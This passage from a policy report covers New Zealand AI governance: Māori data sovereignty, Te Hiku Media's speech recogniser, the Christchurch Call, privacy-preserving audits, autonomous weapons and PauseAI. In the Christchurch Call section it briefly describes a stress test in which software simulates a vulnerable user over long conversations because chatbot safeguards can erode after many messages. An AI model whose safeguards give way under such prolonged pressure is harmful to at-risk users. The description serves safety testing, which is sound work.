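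The Tribunal turned to digital data in its 2021 report on Wai 2522, a claim about a Pacific trade agreement. It found that the government had failed to understand and actively protect Māori interests, and had downplayed the risks of the agreement's rules on cross-border data flows and source code. Taiuru says the report defined Māori data as a taonga subject to Māori governance. The Royal Society more cautiously says the Tribunal recognised that the way governments regulate digital data affects Māori knowledge. On that reading, the Crown has a duty to protect Māori interests in data, but the Tribunal did not settle whether every dataset about Māori is a taonga.

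The Tribunal's recommendations are generally not binding, and Taiuru complains that the whole of government ignores those on data. The Tribunal's recommendations can still matter politically. Parliament passed the Māori Language Act a year after the Tribunal's 1986 report, and *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) credits that report with helping to make iwi radio possible.

### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

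Te Hiku Media, one of those iwi stations, belongs to five iwi in the Far North. Since 1990 it has recorded elders whose speech shows little influence from English. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article by Lee for the chipmaker Nvidia, describes an archive with about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late 19th century. Staff wanted to transcribe the archive, but doing so by hand was too slow.

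To train software to do the job, Te Hiku needed recordings matched with text. It first asked elders to read phrases aloud at the station, then opened the project to everyone. It contacted every Māori community group it could find, including performing arts troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that recorded the most, according to *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of audio.

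Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, using open-source software from Mozilla. It later switched to Nvidia's open-source version of a newer design, the Conformer, and trained it from scratch on Māori and New Zealand English. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) reported in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours by that year. For recordings from the archive, one person transcribed the audio and a senior language expert checked the result.

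Speech recognition systems are usually judged by their word error rate. Testers compare the software's transcript with a correct one, count the words it got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says 100 words and the software gets six wrong, leaves out three and adds one, the rate is 10%. On Te Hiku's own test, its system's rate fell from 27% to 10%.

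Lee said the software was 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, but did not name the test. If accuracy means 100% minus the error rate, the software makes about eight mistakes per 100 words of Māori and 18 per 100 words of mixed speech. Transcripts with that many mistakes are good enough for searching an archive, but a person would still have to correct them before publication.

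### Did it beat the big companies?

*Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) cites a Time magazine report that Te Hiku's system outperformed similar attempts by major international technology companies. If that is right, it did so with far fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during a model's training). Te Hiku's model has 120 million, compared with 1 billion for Meta's multilingual speech model and 1.55 billion for the large version of OpenAI's Whisper.

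But the comparison depends on the test. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes how Te Hiku built its own benchmark from 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930. Te Hiku had good reasons to reject FLEURS, a standard multilingual test. The Māori portion of FLEURS has only four speakers, two of whom pronounce the language poorly, and its sentences are translations from Wikipedia with beginners' grammatical mistakes. Te Hiku's model got worse on FLEURS as it got better at native speech.

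But Te Hiku's benchmark favours its own tool. As Duncan and colleagues acknowledge, it draws on the station's own collection and leans towards the Far North dialect. Te Hiku also keeps the benchmark private to protect the community's control of its data, so outsiders cannot check the results. The results suggest that by 2024 Te Hiku had the better tool for the speech its own community cares about. Large companies' models have improved a great deal since, and by July 2025 Taiuru was calling generative AI "very good" at Māori.

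Te Hiku's most distinctive advantage may be its ability to judge when a model is fit to release. Far North speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like *hakarongo*. One new version had a better overall error rate, which on its own would have favoured release, but it began getting these words wrong, turning *whakamua* (forward) into the meaningless *haka mua*. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to link the sound too strongly with the letter h. They held the model back until they had fixed the problem with about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic mixed speech.

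A newer project has gone further in restricting access. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato developed a synthetic Māori voice from about 10 hours of recordings of one expert speaker. In February 2026 the voice was nearing public release, and other iwi could adapt it to their own dialects, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026). *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reported that by May Keegan was instead discussing guardianship with the speaker's three iwi.

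### The Kaitiakitanga License

Te Hiku shares its tools under what it calls the Kaitiakitanga License, which has a separate version for each tool. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the interface through which other people's software can use its language models. Its main terms are:

- Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions align with tikanga and Māori values.
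- Te Hiku remains the guardian of the tools.
- Users may not employ them for certain purposes. Kukutai (2024), in an article on how Indigenous communities protect their data, lists surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (collections of language for research or training) among the banned uses.
- People who submit data for processing remain its guardians.
- They may let Te Hiku use that data to improve its services, if the tikanga associated with the data allows it.

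Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for Rongo, a pronunciation app, covers recordings of learners' voices, which stay on the phone unless the learner chooses to share them. Te Hiku becomes the guardian of any shared recording and of the scores the app gave it. It may use both to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only for purposes consistent with reviving the language.

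These terms are not open source, since an open-source licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose. Te Hiku objects that most Māori lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so giving everything away would mainly help others. Te Hiku has itself benefited from open-source software, but it would risk more by sharing its own work. Nvidia loses little when a small broadcaster uses its tools, whereas Te Hiku could lose its main asset if a large company took its recordings. Te Hiku also calls the licence a work in progress. That suits a community still working out its rules, but a company would be reluctant to build a product on terms that might change.

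### If a foreign company wants the recordings

Suppose an American company wants Te Hiku's recordings to train a commercial speech model. It could ask for them, or it could scrape whatever it finds online:

| | If it asks | If it scrapes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | It needs permission from whoever holds the rights | Copying in New Zealand probably infringes; elsewhere, local law decides |
| Privacy Act | Te Hiku needs grounds to disclose living speakers' information and, generally, comparable safeguards overseas | The Act covers the company only if it does business in New Zealand, and has exceptions for public information |
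| Kaitiakitanga License | Te Hiku can refuse, or set conditions that benefit Māori | The company may never have agreed to the terms |
| Te Mana Raraunga's principles | The communities must consent and keep control of later uses | A clear breach, but with no legal penalty |

Getting permission would be complicated even if Te Hiku were willing. Te Hiku told contributors they would still own their audio, so the company might need their permission too. Under the principles, Te Hiku would also have to consider the communities whose stories and dialects are in the recordings. But an agreement is possible. In 2024 RNZ let Te Hiku use recordings from RNZ's archive on conditions set out in *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (RNZ, 2024). Nobody could make money from the access, Te Hiku could reuse the material only as agreed, and there would be a review of how well the resulting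 tools handled dialects.

The law gives the oldest speakers the least protection if a company scrapes recordings of them. The Privacy Act generally covers only living people, so it does little for an elder who died in the 1990s. Copyright protects a particular recording but not the language in it, and it eventually expires, whereas guardianship under tikanga does not.

The company may also have a defence abroad, because an American court might decide that training a model is fair use, which needs no permission. A copyright licence cannot forbid what the law already allows. Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, accepts this limit on its own licences. Te Hiku would also first have to find out that the company had used its recordings, and it is very hard to tell from a finished model what data it was trained on. The Royal Society thinks Whisper's developers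 probably trained it on Māori-language data scraped from the web without access rights.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly say that the definition of Māori data is too broad. Māori are nearly a fifth of the population, so the census, hospital records and tax files all contain data about them, and the word "environments" in the definition could cover most maps. Defenders can reply that governance need not mean exclusive control, and that the principles allow Māori to declare data open. That answers the fear of a veto over all this data, but agencies still need to know how to treat different kinds of data. Taiuru asked 39 government bodies how they defined Māori data. Sixteen had no definition, ten had written their own, and 28 had no staff time allocated to Māori data.

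Who speaks for Māori is also disputed. Taiuru himself criticises the best-known frameworks, including Te Mana Raraunga's, as led by researchers and lacking accountability to communities. Te Hiku addresses this by being accountable to the five iwi that own it. This works for a recording with a known speaker and a home region, but is harder to apply to national statistics or to Māori who have little contact with their iwi. Even among Te Hiku's five iwi, 84% of members live outside the Far North.

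Individuals may disagree with the group. A fluent speaker might want every AI company to have her voice so that her grandchildren can talk to a chatbot in Māori. Te Mana Raraunga calls for a balance between individual and collective rights in its principles, but adds that collective rights will prevail "in some contexts", without specifying which. Te Hiku gives individuals more choice in practice. Rongo lets learners decide whether to share, and nothing in its licence stops a speaker from making new recordings for someone else.

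Perhaps the most practical worry is that restrictions will leave Māori poorly served by the AI most people use. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, has called it unacceptable that global companies still lag in Māori pronunciation, according to RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024). Yet withholding good recordings may prolong the problem. Jones's side can answer that companies could pay for access or use Te Hiku's tools, and that a bad model can teach learners bad Māori. Taiuru notes that generative AI has developed a Māori "dialect". Māori has only about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, so chatbot output could change the language. But chatbots learned Māori without Te Hiku's archive, so keeping it closed will not stop them from producing the language, and it may deprive them of the native speech that would most improve them.

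Finally, the licence is hard to enforce against anyone who ignores it. Te Hiku's best protection is its interface, which turns users' audio into transcripts without giving them the archive. Many Māori organisations lack such infrastructure. Of 85 iwi web domains that Taiuru examined, 62 had both their email and their websites, including membership databases, hosted overseas. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, wants to bring data about the land and water around Papawai Marae, a Māori community centre, back to servers on that land, according to Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*.

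### What Māori leaders want from government

Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published a Māori data governance model in 2023 and added an AI framework in October 2025. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reported that Te Kāhui Raraunga wants agencies to monitor AI for bias and to be able to change or abandon systems that prove prejudiced. It also wants an overhaul of the Algorithm Charter, a whole-of-government AI policy, an independent monitoring body and a public register of algorithms. Much of this resembles what the Otago researchers recommended in 2019, and it would protect everyone. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who led the work, said that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction", but she wanted people to have a say before anyone used their data or images for AI.

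The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's 2026 report, *AI and Digital Technologies*, goes further on the Treaty. It calls for Māori to have meaningful influence over how AI systems are governed and used, and for any national approach to treat Māori data sovereignty as foundational. Māori technology leaders are also starting their own ventures, such as a partnership to put tikanga at the centre of AI (Tukaki, *Māori-Led AI*, August 2026).

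Taiuru found no mention of the Treaty or of Māori data sovereignty principles in the government's 2025 strategy, though it adopts the OECD's more general principles. He also lists five existing statutes that deal with the Treaty and data, so the subject was not new to officials. Yet MBIE used the strategy to showcase the Te Hiku speech recogniser, which it had helped to fund.

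## Whether New Zealand should follow or lead on international AI rules

National and ACT want New Zealand to be a fast follower on AI rules. Their critics reply that New Zealand has shaped international norms before and could do so again on AI. A country can do both, by copying other countries' laws at home while campaigning for new standards abroad. The main disagreement is over whether a small country's campaigns achieve enough to be worth the effort. The best test is the Christchurch Call, which New Zealand launched with France in 2019.

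### What the Christchurch Call asked for

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Platforms removed millions of copies of the video in the first 24 hours (Wolbers, 2024, *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*). Two months later, 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies adopted the Christchurch Call (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*).

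The commitments are voluntary. In the text of the Christchurch Call, governments promise to enforce their laws against terrorist content and to counter the causes of extremism, for example through education. The companies' promises are more specific:

- try to prevent people from uploading terrorist and violent extremist content, and remove it permanently;
- reduce the risk of livestreamed attacks, including by picking out content for review in real time;
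- report regularly on how much of this content they find and remove;
- review algorithms that may drive users towards it, and make changes where they do.

Governments and companies also agreed to work out a joint response for the hours after an attack, and to respect human rights, including free expression. The American digital rights group EFF was concerned that the Call did not clearly define terrorism and that it aimed to "eliminate" terrorist content. A company that takes that goal literally may delete news reports and evidence of war crimes as well as propaganda.

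### Studying algorithms without seeing the data

The Call's promise about algorithms led to a research project. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, according to AmCham New Zealand. The partners wanted to learn how recommendation algorithms affect what people see, and eventually whether those algorithms contribute to radicalisation. Outside researchers need the platforms' data to study this, but platforms are reluctant to share users' private information or their own trade secrets.

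OpenMined's solution was to bring the researchers' code to the data. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how this worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

1. Dailymotion put its real data on a secure server and gave the researchers made-up data in the same format.
2. The researchers used the made-up data to write their code, then sent Dailymotion the code and the question they wanted to answer.
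3. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and approved it.
4. The code ran on the real data, and the researchers received only the results.

LinkedIn offered about 70 million rows of data, each showing the top-ranked post in someone's feed during one session. According to OpenDP, the project behind the software, LinkedIn also required differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Including or removing one person can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e* to the power of a number called epsilon. If epsilon were 0.1, for example, the probability could rise by no more than about 11%. LinkedIn's data managers set a privacy budget, which limits how much the answers can reveal.

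According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. The published audits cover only these two platforms.

This was a real technical advance, but the findings concern subjects such as LinkedIn job posts. None is about extremism, which motivated the Christchurch attack. The platforms could also refuse any question, so the method works best with companies that have little to hide. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to be more transparent, and OpenMined thinks its method could help them comply.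 New Zealand helped show that such audits were possible, but making reluctant companies agree to them takes a much larger market.

OpenMined has since used the software in an AI safety trial with the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute could test a model without seeing its inner workings, and Anthropic could not see the test questions. The trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, so no confidential information was at risk.

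### Did platforms change their behaviour?

The best evidence that they did comes from a 2022 mass shooting at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, which the gunman also livestreamed. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) reports that the Call's crisis protocol helped achieve a comprehensive takedown of the footage. Christopher Luxon, no political ally of the Call's founder, Jacinda Ardern, has also cited the case as a success. But it is only one case, and platforms had their own reasons to avoid another Christchurch.

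The improvement may not have lasted. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Ardern told Axios that companies had often not used the protocols properly and that some were moderating less, which she linked to budget and job cuts. Participants at an April 2026 conference were still worried about falling moderation standards on major platforms, according to Wilton Park's *Artificial intelligence, online platforms and extremist content* (2026). Wolbers adds that when the large platforms tightened their rules, extremists moved to less moderated sites such as 4chan and Gab.

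Nobody can say much more than this because the Call has been poor at checking its members. Axios reported in 2023 that signatories had virtually no reporting requirements, and that Google and Microsoft were the only companies in a new progress report. The Call's advisory network, made up of more than 50 civil society organisations and individuals, tried to assess how well governments were keeping their promises. Governments objected to the finished reports, and some threatened to stop dealing with the network if it published them. A majority of the network's members voted to shelve them. The Internet Governance Project (2023), a group at Georgia Tech, resigned in protest, saying the process provided "only the appearance of accountability". The Algorithm Charter has much the same weakness.

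### The Call after government funding

Luxon's government stopped funding the Call in July 2024. He called the change "a natural step", according to Newstalk ZB's *Prime Minister Luxon confirms Christchurch Call will no longer receive taxpayer funding* (2024), and Ardern stayed on as patron. ACT said more bluntly, in *Taxpayers off the hook for Ardern's pet project* (2024), that it had never been clear why New Zealand taxpayers should pay for the Call.

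The Call is now a charitable foundation. In the year to March 2025 it had income of NZ$3.7 million and spent NZ$2.3 million, according to the Charities Register. Its supporters include the Carnegie Corporation, an American philanthropic foundation, which gave it a two-year grant in March 2026. Wolbers, who used to work for Meta's Oversight Board, expected contributions from technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft, and argued that paying would make them take the process more seriously. Their money could also make the foundation reluctant to criticise them. This is a serious risk because the Call had trouble publishing criticism even when a government was funding it.

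OpenAI and Anthropic joined the Call in November 2023, and much of its recent work concerns chatbots. The foundation is working with Digital Public Square, a nonprofit, to build a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of radicalisation. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that software simulates a vulnerable user over a long conversation, because a chatbot's safeguards can break down after many messages. Human and AI judges then score the replies against a rubric that experts helped write, with the experts' scores as the standard. Windeler and Rice planned to publish results later in 2026.

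The foundation has also discussed a chatbot with ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired to direct users in crisis to helplines. The chatbot would talk to people who show signs of extremism and refer them to human services. In April ThroughLine had no release date and had not decided whether to alert the authorities about dangerous users, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).

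### Could AI be the next Christchurch Call?

In *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (April 2026), four New Zealand academics, including Lensen and Plaut, argue that the country could work with like-minded governments to press big technology companies for safeguards such as watermarks on AI output, mandatory human oversight, bias audits and standards for reporting environmental impact. They see Māori data sovereignty as an example of responsible data use that New Zealand can already offer, and think local companies could profit from a reputation for trustworthy AI.

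The Christchurch Call shows that a small country can get large companies to negotiate, but it had advantages that this proposal lacks. It followed an atrocity in New Zealand, which gave Ardern a moral authority that no prime minister would have on bias audits. Its goal was narrow, and hardly any company wanted to be seen defending livestreamed murder. "Fairer, safer AI" covers many goals, some of which would cost companies money, and the EU is already writing rules on several of them. New Zealand would also be asking companies to accept mandatory human oversight abroad that it does not require at home.

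A narrower campaign would have a better chance. It could focus on how chatbots should treat users who seem to be planning violence, since the foundation already works on this and leading AI companies have joined the Call. It would also need to fix the Call's main fault, for example by having companies agree at the start to publish independent assessments of their performance.

### Binding rules for autonomous weapons

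New Zealand has for years wanted binding international rules on one use of AI, autonomous weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2021 the Labour government backed legally binding prohibitions and limits on these weapons. Phil Twyford, its disarmament minister, called the prospect of delegating the decision to kill to machines "abhorrent", according to Inside Government.

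Luxon's Cabinet reaffirmed the policy in 2024, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT). At the UN General Assembly, New Zealand co-sponsored a 2023 resolution asking the Secretary-General to report on autonomous weapons. In Geneva, it takes part in the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. It supports a two-tier approach there, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, according to a diplomat's statement to the group in MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

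New Zealand also endorsed a voluntary American-led declaration on military AI in early 2024, but MFAT describes such initiatives as interim measures on the way to binding law. This is nearly the opposite of the government's light-touch approach to civilian AI. The stakes may justify the difference, since the harm from a badly designed weapon is hard to undo. Still, the ministers who warn against regulating hypothetical harms at home have backed a treaty on weapons that did not appear to be in use when the policy began.

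The talks have been slow. New Zealand urged the expert group to make the most of its mandate, which was to finish preferably by the end of 2025. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years, without deciding whether they would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). New Zealand is a small country on the side of the majority, which cannot outvote the countries that make the weapons because decisions require consensus.

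New Zealand's position may also become harder to maintain at home. The Defence Force wants long-range attack drones, which explode on reaching their target, by October 2027 and may spend up to NZ$300 million on them, according to News Wire's *New Zealand Defence Force plans to have kamikaze drones in service* (2026). Such drones are not necessarily autonomous weapons, because a person may choose the target, but New Zealand will need to decide how much of that choice to leave to software. News Wire's *Labour rejects Ukraine drone offer, questions $12bn defence plan* (2026) reported that Labour said before the election it would not support buying lethal autonomous weapons and would back a ban. MFAT set up a working group of officials and outside experts on autonomous weapons in 2022, but has paused its meetings.

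### Trade agreements, the OECD and AI summits

Most of New Zealand's other commitments on AI are non-binding. It adheres to the OECD's AI Principles, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supported expert projects on responsible AI. The group partnered with the OECD in 2024.

New Zealand, Chile and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement in 2020. It was one of the first trade agreements with an article on AI. Under that article, the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI. They must also try to take account of internationally recognised principles, including transparency, fairness and explainability. Because the parties only have to try, a country could meet these obligations with voluntary guidance alone. The agreement is better evidence that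 New Zealand can start an agreement other countries want to join. South Korea joined in 2024, and China has applied.

New Zealand has mostly followed other countries at the AI summits. It was not among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. In 2024 it signed the Seoul ministerial statement on safety, innovation and inclusion. In 2025 it signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. None of the three is binding.

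### The case for a global pause

Some campaigners think this is far too little. PauseAI, an international movement, wants a treaty to pause the development of AI smarter than humans. It argues that companies are racing to build such AI without the safety measures expected of aeroplanes or medicines, and that people could lose control of the systems.

The movement has barely started in New Zealand. By May 2026, PauseAI had held a first online meeting to explore forming a New Zealand chapter, and the listing for its *Pause AI New Zealand Meet-up* shows two attendees. Another group, AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, has co-hosted an event on AI careers and safety research where PauseAI's Australian branch spoke. The academic side is larger, though most of its members work more on AI's present harms than on loss of control. More than 20 experts signed the open letter calling for regulation.

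In September 2026, several academics discussed a global AI slowdown in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026). Lensen would "love to see" an agreement but thought it unlikely in the current political climate. He contrasted the Montreal Protocol with the Paris Agreement on climate change, which missed its temperature goal. The Montreal Protocol succeeded in protecting the ozone layer, he said, because the harmful chemicals had a clear alternative and switching cost much less. AI looks more like climate change in both respects. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, also expected commercial and strategic rivalry to hinder an agreement, but pointed out that countries had limited nuclear technology in similarly tense times.

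Mudgway's main concern was that arguments about future models could distract from the harm current ones do, such as sexualised deepfakes, which disproportionately target women and girls. New Zealand can act on deepfakes without waiting for other countries. PauseAI could fairly answer that rules on deepfakes would do nothing about a dangerous model trained in California or Shenzhen, and that a treaty can be difficult to achieve and still be necessary. But New Zealand trains no frontier models, so its agreement to pause would change little by itself. To have influence, it would have to persuade other countries, and Lensen suggested joining forces with other middle powers.

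Lensen agreed with the government that New Zealand could not compete to build the largest models, and he wanted the country to be known for adopting AI critically and responsibly. He and several of the others thought this required a domestic institution. Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington, one of the Otago researchers who had called for a regulator in 2019, linked a national body to New Zealand's ability to participate properly in international discussions about AI.
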